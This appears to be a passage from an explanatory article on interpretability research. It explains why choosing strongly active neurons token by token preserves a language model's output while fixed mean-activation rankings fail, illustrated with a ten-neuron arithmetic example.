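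The number is much smaller for a single narrow behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 200 neurons to reproduce how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They picked the neurons with gradients, held the others at their mean activations instead of zero, and measured only the gap between the two verb forms. This is a far less demanding test than preserving the model's predictions on ordinary text.

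### Why activation strength works for one token and fails as a fixed ranking

Tigges and colleagues found that a model depends most on a neuron when that neuron fires strongly. Yet in the removal tests described earlier, ranking units once by mean activation and removing the lowest 30% destroyed every model. Both results make sense if different neurons are important on different tokens.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons whose outgoing weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each neuron outputs 10 on a different tenth of the tokens and 0.1 on the rest. On any token, one neuron contributes 10² = 100 to the squared size of the layer's output, and the other nine contribute 0.01 each. Switching off the nine weakest neurons on each token therefore removes less than 0.1% of that squared size.

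A fixed ranking can't do this. All ten neurons have the same mean activation, 1.09, so their order is arbitrary. Permanently removing any nine of them loses about 90% of the total.

Choosing neurons separately for each token also keeps a neuron on the rare tokens where it fires very strongly, which its mean activation can hide. Tigges and colleagues also avoid comparing neurons across layers, because they keep the strongest neurons within each layer. The fixed rankings that failed had put neurons from all layers on one scale.

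Even for a single token, activation strength is still only a proxy for a neuron's effect. It is more reliable when the weakest activations are close to zero, because a neuron with almost no output can have little effect unless its outgoing weights are very large.

These results don't identify neurons that an engineer could delete. If each token needed a random 21.5% of the neurons, the share needed in the largest Gemma 3 model, only 0.8% would be unused after 20 tokens. The true figure would be higher because real neurons don't fire at random. But a neuron that is idle on nearly every token may still be essential on the next one.
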